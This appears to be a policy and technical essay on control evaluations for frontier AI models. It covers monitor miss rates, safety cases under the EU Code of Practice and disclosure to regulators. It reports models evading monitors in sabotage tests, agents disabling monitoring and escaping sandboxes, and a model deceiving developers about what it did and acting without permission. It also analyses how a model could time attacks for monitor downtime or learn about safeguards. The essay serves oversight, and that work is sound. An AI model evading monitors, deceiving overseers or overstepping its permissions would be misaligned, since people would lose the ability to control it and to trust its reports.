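A model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, has been one of the most useful things for a monitor to read, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

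The testers in a control evaluation assume a hostile model, so the relevant tests in the system card are those in which OpenAI told the model to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack, but it caught substantially fewer once the model knew about the monitor. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught them all. A developer should therefore test its monitor with the same access to the model's work that the monitor has in normal use. The model in the test should also know about the monitoring, since a model used inside the company may well find out.

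Results also depend on what counts as catching sabotage. In the sabotage test on its reconstructed systems, OpenAI used a sensitive monitor designed for that environment, with little concern for false alarms. The monitor missed almost no sabotage when it had access to the full record. OpenAI also tried the monitoring system it uses in practice, which pages the security team only for the highest-priority alerts. In that test, the model sometimes kept its sabotage below that priority.

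Both measurements are legitimate. The sensitive monitor's result shows whether there was detectable evidence of sabotage, while the production system's result shows whether someone would have been paged about it. Only the production result can support a claim about the company's actual safeguards, because the company does not use the sensitive monitor as a safeguard and a late alert counts as a miss.

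Something similar can happen by accident. Engineers who see which attacks got through will naturally adjust the monitor to catch them. If the team then repeats the same attacks, the miss rate will fall even if the monitor is no better at catching anything else. The Code's glossary addresses the general problem by listing measures to keep test data out of training. OpenAI applied that principle when it tested resistance to malicious prompts, taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

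The team running a control evaluation should set aside some attacks that the engineers who maintain the safeguards never see, and replace them once they have been used. If the monitor misses 1% of the familiar attacks and 8% of the ones set aside, the developer should report the 8%.

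## Arguing from the test result to a finding of acceptable risk

A developer with a well-measured miss rate still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make that decision but sets no numerical limit. Each signatory writes its own criteria, applies them to its model, and defends the criteria and their application to the AI Office. In California, the decision matters mainly if the developer promised in its own framework to make it.

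### What the provider has to decide

In Zacherl's copy of the Code, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger that a model can reach. Signatories may use other criteria for some risks, but they must define tiers for the four risks that the Code specifies, including loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. The definitions may also include propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics".

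METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes a measurable tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it can solve, half of the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer could write a similar tier for loss of control, which the internal coding model would reach if, with the safeguards switched off, it completed half of a fixed set of sabotage tasks that would take a skilled engineer eight hours.

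The signatory must then apply a safety margin. It must allow for the model improving after the assessment, for evaluators failing to draw out the model's full abilities, and for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The signatory therefore can't simply compare its measured miss rate with its limit, however good the test was.

Measure 4.2 bars a signatory from proceeding unless it finds the risks acceptable. It also requires the signatory to act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. The measure lists restricting the model's availability on the market or withdrawing it, adding mitigations, and repeating the assessment. Market restrictions would do little to reduce the risk from a model that writes code inside the company, so the developer would have to remove the model's access to live systems or improve the safeguards around it.

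### Why a miss rate cannot replace the tiers

A single rule that the risk is acceptable if the miss rate is below 1% would not comply with Measure 4.1, because it leaves out capabilities. Capabilities matter because a weak model behind poor safeguards and a strong model behind excellent ones could both have a miss rate of 1%, yet the strong model might do much more damage if the monitor broke down for a night. The tier reflects this difference in how much depends on the safeguards.

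An earlier edition of the template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which follows the third draft of the Code, has a tier that depends on both the model and its monitor. A model reaches this "deceptive alignment" tier if it is aware and stealthy enough to undermine human control without detection, "even when its outputs are being actively monitored". A control evaluation could measure this almost directly, but a developer could then move its model down a tier by using a better monitor, without changing the model. A developer that wants such a tier should measure it against a fixed reference monitor, and use its real monitor's miss rate to judge separately whether the safeguards are good enough for the tier.

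A signatory can address that question in its framework, which under Measure 1.1 of the Code must describe the mitigations that each tier will require. For the eight-hour tier, the developer could require a monitor on every code change and a miss rate whose upper confidence bound stays below 3%. The developer can also use the miss rate to estimate the probability and severity of harm, as Measure 3.4 requires, but for that it also needs to know how often the model could try to cause harm and what happens when the safeguards catch it.

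### Setting out the safety case

Developers can organise this reasoning as a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The method comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

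Measure 7.2 requires much the same content, though it doesn't use the term. A signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including its safety margins, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. That list matters a great deal for a control argument because such an argument applies only to one model in one setting.

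For the coding model, a developer that had recorded 4 misses in 400 attempts could argue as follows.

| Part of the argument | Claim | Evidence | When the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | The main danger is a change that switches off security logging and reaches the live system unnoticed | Risk scenarios, and a list of the systems the model can change | The model gains access to a system that the scenarios leave out |
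| Assumed ability | The model is no better at sabotage than the test team | Capability evaluations, and the success rates of human and AI attackers | The model reaches the next tier |
| Tested safeguards | The monitor and reviewers miss at most 2.3% of attempts | The control evaluation | The developer replaces the monitor, or reviewers get much more work |
| Response after detection | A caught attempt ends access for every copy of the model before another attempt can succeed | Unannounced drills, timed from the attempt to the loss of access | A drill takes too long, or an alert goes unanswered |

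Each claim depends on the others. If the model is better at sabotage than the testers, the 2.3% is too low, and if the response is slow, even a correct 2.3% may leave a large risk. An assessor should therefore not average a weak row with the strong ones.

The conditions in the last column need to be specific enough for someone to notice when they occur. For example, a manager can check whether reviewers handle more than 60 changes a day. "The safeguards become less effective" is too vague to use, because nobody would know when it had happened.

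### Repeated attempts and the response to an alert

Developers can easily leave out the response after detection because a control evaluation can produce a miss rate without testing it. A small calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose the miss rate is 1% and the model makes 100 attempts, each independent of the rest. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

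Now suppose the model loses access as soon as the safeguards catch one attempt. It can then succeed only if its first attempt gets through, because otherwise it never makes a second. Its total chance of success is 1%, whether it planned 100 attempts or 10,000.

A developer could report the same 1% miss rate in either case, so the evidence has to include the response. The number of attempts is plausible for a model that works on code all day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

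Most real responses will fall somewhere between these two cases. Let m be the miss rate, n the number of attempts the model would make, and r the chance that a caught attempt actually ends its access. The model gets another attempt only if the safeguards caught the last one and the response failed, which happens with probability q = (1 − m)(1 − r). Adding up the chances of a first success at each attempt gives:

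P(at least one success) = m × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

For a miss rate of 1% and up to 100 attempts, the results are:

| Chance that a caught attempt ends access | Total chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| 0% | 63% |

The table assumes that the response fails at random, so a model that survives one alert will probably not survive the next. This makes an unreliable response look surprisingly good. If there is instead a 10% chance that the response never works, perhaps because staff have learned to dismiss the alerts or the model has disabled them, the model's total chance of success is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 63%, or about 7%. A developer that assumed random failures at the same 10% rate would report 1.1%.

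Delay causes a similar problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the targets OpenAI set after the Hugging Face incident. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system raising a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both steps took the full time, a model that tried once a minute could make 60 more attempts after the first. At a 1% miss rate, the chance that at least one of the 61 attempts succeeded would be about 46%.

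OpenAI has since reported faster responses. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when a model reached the live internet in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident with its newer safeguards. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

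Thirty minutes would have been fast enough to prevent that breach if the team had acted on the alert. It might not be fast enough to stop a model from switching off logging, which could take seconds. The developer should therefore set a time limit for each harmful outcome, based on how long the damage would take.

Stopping the model is now probably the quickest step in responding to an alert. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The monitor can also trigger the stop automatically. If a person has to decide, most of the delay will come from noticing the alert and judging whether it is real. A drill that starts when someone presses the stop button would not measure that delay.

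Two other circumstances can undo the benefit of a quick response. If the developer runs 100 copies of the model and each makes one attempt at the same moment, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%, because no alert arrives in time to stop the others. If the developer restores access after each of nine caught attempts without fixing the cause, the model gets ten tries and has a nearly 10% chance of succeeding. The safety case should state whether an alert stops every copy and who decides when to restore access.

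Staff also have to tolerate the response to an alert. No company will withdraw a coding tool over every false alarm. OpenAI explained that the monitor in its long-horizon safeguards could pause a session and alert the user, who could continue the work if the alert was false. That is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but it makes the user part of the safeguard. A control evaluation should therefore count an attempt as a miss if the monitor flagged it but a busy engineer clicked "continue".

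### If the attempts are not independent

The 63% figure depends on each attempt having the same 1% chance of success, whatever happened before. This is rarely true, and the real probability can be higher or lower.

At one extreme, a single fact determines whether all attempts succeed or all fail. For example, there might be a 1% chance that the monitor cannot read the model's coding style at all and so lets every attempt through. A hundred attempts then carry the same 1% risk as one. At the other extreme, 1 kind of sabotage in 100 always works and the rest never do. A model that tried each kind once would be certain to succeed unless something stopped it first.

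Ending access after the first alert protects well against a model that tries different kinds of attack at random, but less well against one that can identify the kind most likely to get through. In the earlier test with 4 misses in 400, one kind of sabotage got through 20% of the time. A model that began with that kind would have a 20% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, and a faster response to alerts wouldn't reduce that chance. The developer should therefore base the argument on the miss rate for the worst kind of attack, unless it can explain why the model could not identify that kind.

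The timing of a model's misbehavior can matter as much as its method. If a monitor works perfectly except for the 1% of the time it is down for maintenance, tests at random times will give a 1% miss rate. But a model that can tell when the monitor is down will wait until then to misbehave. A developer can deal with this by making the model stop whenever the monitor does. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* describes such a "fail-closed" design for Control Room, in which model outputs stop by default if the system fails. A developer could rely on that design here only if it also covered the monitor.

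A model can also learn from its failed attempts. It has little chance to do so if being caught actually ends its access, but other copies may learn if they share notes or can read records of the attempt. The evaluation could test this by letting the attackers see what happened to earlier attempts. If the miss rate rises over successive rounds, the first-round rate underestimates the miss rate for a model with that information.

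### Applying the safety margin

These corrections can change a decision. Suppose the developer's framework requires the total chance of a successful attempt to stay below 5% if the model tries up to 100 times. The control evaluation had 4 misses in 400 attempts, a measured rate of 1%. If the response always works, the total chance is also 1%, which appears to be well below the limit.

The developer first replaces 1% with the upper confidence bound of 2.3%, which keeps the total risk under the limit. It then allows for a 10% chance that the model has disabled the response. Without a response, 100 attempts at 2.3% would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The total risk becomes 0.9 × 2.3% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 11%, which is more than twice the limit.

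The 10% is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. At 3% the total would be about 4.9%, just under the limit. Leaving the number out would amount to setting it at zero. That would be hard to defend, because the Code expressly requires signatories to consider that mitigations might be subverted, and OpenAI has reported internal agents that were able to disable monitoring. The calculation also helps the developer set priorities, because it shows that halving the miss rate would help less than preventing the model from touching the alert system.

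The 5% is the chance of success if the model tries. A developer that believes its model is unlikely to try may multiply the 5% by its estimate of the probability of an attempt. It should then show both figures, because the reduction relies on evidence about the model's intentions, which a control evaluation does not provide. The developer should also explain why a 5% chance is tolerable for the outcome in question, since losing the model's weights would be much worse than losing a day's logs.

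### How developers argue now

The documents that developers have published combine tested safeguards with judgements about the model, and the balance varies with the stage of use.

OpenAI has written the most about safety cases for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

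The proposed safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A developer can test containment and monitoring, and OpenAI recommends attacking its own sandboxes with versions of the models in training, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Alignment training supports a claim about the model's character. The proposal also specifies the response after detection. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a new problem that could invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs.

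OpenAI's proposal also has another member of staff look for holes in the case and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. This process is a useful addition to any control argument because the team that ran the test is the least likely to notice what it left out.

However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's argument changes once staff start to use a model. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxing and security. It has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape, which is close to a control evaluation. As models gain broader access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important.

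The coding model belongs to that later stage. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can give internally deployed models access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A practical reason to rely more on alignment at that stage is that a coding tool would be useless without access to code. But the argument then depends more on judgements about the model's character when the model can do more damage. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools, so it could test that monitoring and base more of the argument on the result.

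OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. According to Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without permission. Deception in tests gives a developer a reason to stop. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well may be safe or may be hiding something. A developer can therefore reasonably withhold a model on behavioural evidence alone without accepting such evidence as enough to release one.

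OpenAI's older capability levels were less suited to assessing loss of control. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. "Undermining Safeguards", the most relevant ability here, was only a research category at the time, as were long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU and California rules. It extends the company's risk assessments to some internal uses, where a model might circumvent oversight.

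*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 overview on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's policy at that time as calling for an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. The quoted wording does not specify whether the reduction has to come from safeguards or from the model's training, so it could support either kind of argument.

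Anthropic had been more precise in a set of sketches from 2024. It considered a case where a developer could not rule out that its model was able to cause a catastrophe, underperform on purpose or undermine monitoring. Such a developer can't argue that the model is too limited to be dangerous. It has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misbehave, and it can't use the model's test scores without explaining why they are genuine.

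Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in the same overview, focuses on who decides. When a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Reaching the threshold is a judgement about the model's capabilities, and the quoted passage lets the plan's writers choose the evidence for it. Google DeepMind's researchers have described how to argue from control, so a plan could include a control evaluation, but a council's approval would not show that the safeguards had passed one.

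METR, which does not develop frontier models, wrote the clearest requirement for a safety case. In the earlier edition of its template, one tier covers a model that can roughly double the pace of AI progress or replace entry-level researchers. Before using such a model internally, the developer needs a safety case that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration of AI progress. The case draws on security, control and alignment, and both a governance board and an outside organisation should approve it. METR conceded that methods for building and criticising such cases are limited, especially for misaligned models, and it does not present the template as sufficient to make the risks acceptable.

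### Strategies nobody has tested

Critics of the control argument can accept all of the arithmetic and still object that it is based on the wrong attacker. The miss rate covers only the attacks that the testers tried, and a more capable model may find a strategy that none of them considered.

OpenAI's experience supports this. During limited internal use of a long-running model, the company observed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured, and it paused access. It later replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. New safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they still missed to be low severity. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about, but much weaker evidence about the next model, whose actions will differ from the recorded ones.

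InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models' capabilities grow. A miss rate measured on one generation of models is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the next.

Some safeguards do not depend on predicting the model's strategy. A program that checks every minute whether security logging is still on will detect that it has stopped, however the model disabled it, as long as the model cannot tamper with the check. Removing the model's access to the logging system has the same advantage. Developers can also rely less on known attacks by basing the safety case on outcomes and the model's access. If they also end that access at any sign of sabotage, a new strategy has to work the first time.

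The rest of the reply is that a control argument should cover only models up to a stated capability tier and expire when a model passes it. The Code's tiers therefore determine how long a developer can rely on the miss rate. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a similar approach for the whole industry, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

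Choosing the measure for such a threshold is difficult. OpenAI suggested combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains could include better planning of sabotage. For a loss-of-control tier, a developer would do better to measure sabotage directly, with the safeguards switched off, and use general measures as an early warning.

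The objection also applies to arguments from the model's character. A developer that relies on good behaviour in tests also has to assume that a more capable model will behave well in situations nobody tried, and a deceptive model could fake the evidence. Control evaluations at least let the developer choose a stronger attacker. That advantage ends when a model becomes better at sabotage than any team of people and models available to test it. The developer can then no longer support the row on assumed ability in its safety case, and under Measure 4.2 it needs a different argument or has to stop.

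## Reporting the results and having outsiders check them

Once a developer has written its safety case, it must show the evidence to people who did not help write it. The laws give each of these readers a different share of the evidence. In the invented test with 4 misses in 400 attempts, the team tried 20 kinds of sabotage 20 times each, and all 4 misses came from one kind. A developer covered by all of the laws could divide that evidence as follows.

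| Reader | What the reader would get | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The full argument, the miss rate for each kind of sabotage, the test method, sample records and the limits of each safeguard | Unredacted, by the date of release |
| The public | Summaries of the risk assessment and its results, and a general description of the safeguards | On the developer's website, with some details removed |
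| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the assessment of internal use | Confidential; every three months or on the developer's own schedule |
| New York's new office | The same summary | Confidential, but the office may share it with the Attorney General |
| External evaluators | The model, information about the safeguards, earlier results, and time to make their own attempts | They protect commercial secrets but control the publication of their findings |
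| Auditors (in Illinois, from 2028) | The framework, the dated test plan, the full log and the records of decisions | Unredacted, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking |

The versions can differ in detail but must be consistent. If the developer tells the public that the safeguards missed 1% of attempts but tells the AI Office that they missed 20% of one kind, the public summary could be misleading under the state laws. The developer could fix this by adding that the miss rate varied by kind of attempt and reached 20%, without naming the kind.

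### What goes into the Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code, in Zacherl's copy, set out the contents of a Model Report. Several items bear directly on control:

- how the model has been used and is expected to be used, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models";
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any comparison with human performance;
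- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations;
- the security mitigations and how they meet the Security Goal;
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received;
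- changes that affect how well mitigations work, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

Under the first item, a signatory whose coding model writes training scripts for a successor must disclose this. It must also disclose whether the model monitors other models. An official would want to know that before trusting a miss rate that depends on the monitoring.

A control evaluation is well suited to the comparison of risks. If the team ran the same 400 attempts with the safeguards switched off and 380 succeeded, the signatory can report that number alongside the 4 that succeeded with the safeguards on. Without the result from the runs with safeguards off, the office can't rule out that only 4 succeeded because the attempts were weak.

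The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. A signatory should be equally specific about its monitor. It could report, for example, that the monitor reads code changes but not the messages the model sends to engineers. An official can follow that up, unlike a general statement that no monitor is perfect.

With 4 misses among 400 records, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including one. The office can ask for more samples, but it would need 211 of the 400 for a 95% chance. The chance is much higher if the signatory treats each of the 20 kinds of sabotage as a separate evaluation and sends five records of each. If all 4 misses are in the weak kind, five of its 20 records would include at least one about 72% of the time.

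This doesn't have to depend on chance, because the Code also requires any records that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk". A record of sabotage that got past every safeguard surely does, so the signatory should send all four. It should also attach what the monitor flagged, what the reviewer decided and when. The Code requires only the model's inputs and outputs, which would show an official what the model did but not whether anyone caught it.

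### Timing and access

Signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may not redact it unless national security laws that apply to them require the redaction. They can submit it through a public link or a secure channel that the office specifies, and the secure channel is clearly the right choice for a control evaluation.

If the office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, Measure 7.7 lets the signatory deliver the report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim report with its justification for accepting the risks and any material changes in the risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include evaluation results, because a different measure covers them. For up to three weeks, the office could therefore have the justification without the results that support it, while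 customers already use the model. A signatory that relies on a control evaluation should attach the results anyway, since Measure 7.2 calls for a "detailed" justification.

A developer does not have to write a Model Report for a model it never releases. If it later releases the model, the report must describe how the model was used before then, so months of internal coding work would be reported only afterwards. Measure 10.1 separately requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least 10 years after release, in case the office requests them.

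The public gets much less. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary must describe the assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the measure does not require it to mark the removals.

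Businesses that build a signatory's model into their own products have good reason to want the signatory's miss rate, though the signatory might conclude that nobody outside needs to know it. A bank deciding how closely to supervise an agent can assess the risk better if it knows how the model behaved under the provider's supervision, even though the provider's miss rate does not apply to the bank's supervision.

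### Transparency reports in California and New York

California and New York require a public document instead of a detailed file for the regulator. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the duty to publish a transparency report before or when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all of this information satisfies the duty.

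The New York State Senate's text requires the same contents. Neither statute requires sample records, test methods, sample sizes or the limitations of safeguards. A developer could summarise the invented test as "testing supported our conclusion that monitoring is effective", and a reader could not tell whether there were 4 misses or 40. It is debatable whether that sentence counts as a summary of "results". Publishing the number of attempts and misses would avoid the dispute and take only one line.

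If the framework names control evaluations as part of assessing internal use, the reference to assessments "pursuant to" the framework arguably means that a summary of the result belongs in the public report when the model is released, as well as in the confidential summary that the developer sends to the state. A developer that wants to keep the result confidential may therefore be tempted to leave the test out of its framework. It could not then use the framework to show the public, and perhaps a court, that it had planned to test its safeguards.

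Both states allow redactions "necessary to protect" trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

"Necessary" is a strict standard, and a compliance lead should apply it to each detail separately. A description of the one kind of sabotage that got through could help someone repeat it, so public safety justifies removing it. No one could learn from the number 4 how to get past a reviewer. A developer could call the number a trade secret, but would have to explain how competitors could use it.

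Neither statute specifies who may inspect the retained information. An attorney general could try to obtain it through an investigation, but nobody routinely reviews redactions. So a developer that redacts an embarrassing number and describes it as "security-sensitive test data" may never have to defend that description.

### How much detail to disclose

Outsiders need to know how strong the attackers were, whether refused instructions counted as attempts, and which version of the monitor ran, because the miss rate depends on these choices. Another team can then repeat the test, and customers and researchers can compare developers. Otherwise, readers have to trust the developer, which benefits from a low miss rate.

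The same details can help an attacker, which in control evaluations is a model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra evaded a reasoning monitor more often once it had information about the monitor. Developers train models partly on public text, so a later model could learn about its predecessor's safeguards from a system card.

A model used inside the company might get access sooner, because it may be able to read the code repository or chat channel that holds a draft Model Report or a log of successful attacks. Redacting the public version doesn't prevent this. The developer should store the test file where none of its models can read it, and should ask external evaluators and auditors to do the same, since many of them also use AI models. The Code's glossary mentions canary strings, which are unique markers that help developers recognise test data and keep it out of training. They are worth adding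 to every sample, but they work only if whoever trains the next model excludes data that contains them.

A developer can report most of the details readers need to judge a test without helping an attacker.

| Detail | Value to a checker | Value to an attacker | Reasonable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts and misses, with the upper bound | High | Very low | Public |
| Who played the attacker, and for how long | High | Low | Public |
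| False-alarm rate and workload of reviewers | High | Moderate | Public in rounded form; exact figures for the AI Office and evaluators |
| Which systems the monitor does not cover | High | High | AI Office, evaluators and auditors |
| Full records of successful sabotage | High | Very high | AI Office and evaluators, through secure channels |

The conflict remains in the last two rows. A developer can resolve it by showing the sensitive details to an outsider who publishes only a judgement. How much the public can rely on that judgement depends on who the outsider is and what they were allowed to do.

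Some critics will reasonably object that a safeguard that works only while it stays secret is a poor one. A control evaluation can test how much a safeguard depends on secrecy. If the attackers know everything the developer plans to publish and the miss rate stays at 1%, publishing adds little risk. If the miss rate rises to 8%, the developer has a good reason to withhold the details, but also a serious problem, because employees know them and a model with enough access may find them out. Reporting 8% in the safety case would then be more honest.

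### What the outside checks cover

An outsider can attack the safeguards, judge whether they are good enough, or confirm that the developer kept its promises. These are quite different jobs, but a company can truthfully announce an "independent review" after any of them. The checks available by late 2026 compare as follows.

| Check | Status | Tests the safeguards? | Judges their adequacy? | Confirms that promises were kept? |
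|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation under the Code | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, if their task includes the safeguards | Can advise; the signatory decides | No |
| AI Office evaluation | A power it may use | Can | Yes | Yes |
| California's and New York's disclosure of third-party involvement | Required disclosure without a required check | No | No | No |
| Illinois audit | Required every year from 2028 | No | Only the company's internal controls | Yes |
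| California's SB 813 | Voluntary | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| California's AB 1405 | Registration of auditors from 2029 | No | No | Regulates the people who confirm it |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary | Not clearly | Not clearly | Probably |

### External evaluators under Appendix 3.5

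The Code comes closest to requiring an outside test of safeguards. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations, in addition to the signatories' own. Those evaluations must follow Appendix 3, which includes the duty to test safety mitigations.

But the appendix does not require outsiders to repeat every internal test. A signatory could ask them for only a capability evaluation and keep the control evaluation in-house. Where the signatory accepts the risk because of its safeguards, outsiders would then not check the most important claim. This would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that evaluations examine mitigations as deeply as the signatory relies on them, but the clause doesn't plainly forbid it. An official should therefore check what the signatory asked its external evaluators to do, not just whether it hired any.

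The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if the signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher than the reference model on light capability benchmarks, and no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations would materially increase the risk. A coding model that gains access to live systems would probably fail the first condition even if it were no more capable than before.

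This exception can leave successive models untested by outsiders. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full risk assessment, and neither condition requires outside testing. A signatory that found no evaluator for its first model could complete the assessment without one, then exempt a second model by comparing it with the first.

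The second exception applies when a signatory fails to find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For a control argument, this could mean a wider safety margin on the miss rate. Few people have experience testing safeguards against a hostile model, so a signatory might search in good faith and still find no one qualified. Measure 7.4 requires a signatory that relies on either exception to justify it in the Model Report. A signatory that did use an evaluator must explain why it chose that one.

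The Code requires an independent evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and to reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The Code doesn't ban payment, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this definition.

Signatories must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This rule keeps developers from studying an outsider's test, but in a control evaluation it also prevents the safeguards from running normally without that permission, because a monitor works by analysing what the model does. The evaluators should permit the monitor and reviewers to work as usual and forbid the developer to use the records to tune the monitor before the test is over.

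The Model Report must include available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows and while leaving the evaluators in control of publication. Evaluators may also tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, instead of leaving this to the signatory. This option would be useful to an evaluator who had, for example, only three days and could not see the monitor.

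California and New York, by contrast, require only that developers disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can lawfully report that none were, or say only that an external organisation tested the model, without saying whether the testing took an afternoon or two months. The statutes do make it easy to involve outside evaluators, because giving them a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it and so does not trigger a transparency report. A useful disclosure would name the evaluator and state whether it tested the safeguards or only the model, how much access it had, and whether it was free to publish.

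### The AI Office's own evaluations

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the broadest powers of any checker in the table. The office may evaluate a model if the answers to its requests are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which could partly make up for the evaluation unit's small staff.

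The Commission may also request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. For a control evaluation, the office would also need access to the monitor, the permissions and the reviewers, and a provider could object that these are not part of the model. Where the provider's own justification depends on them, the office could fairly point that out in reply. It could also use its power to request documents about the safeguards before asking to test them.

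A signatory can make such an evaluation much easier by securely giving the AI Office enough evaluation data, code and documentation to reproduce the results, as the glossary suggests. An official could then rerun the stored attempts against the stored monitor within days. Repeating the human review would take longer, and the reviewers would know that a regulator was watching.

The office, unlike an external evaluator, can reject the signatory's conclusion. Its evaluation is therefore the only check in the table where one body can test the safeguards, find them inadequate and require changes.

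### Annual audits in Illinois

As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, whereas Illinois will require one every year. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, and does not have to run the model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* therefore overstates the requirement when it describes the law as mandating "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models".

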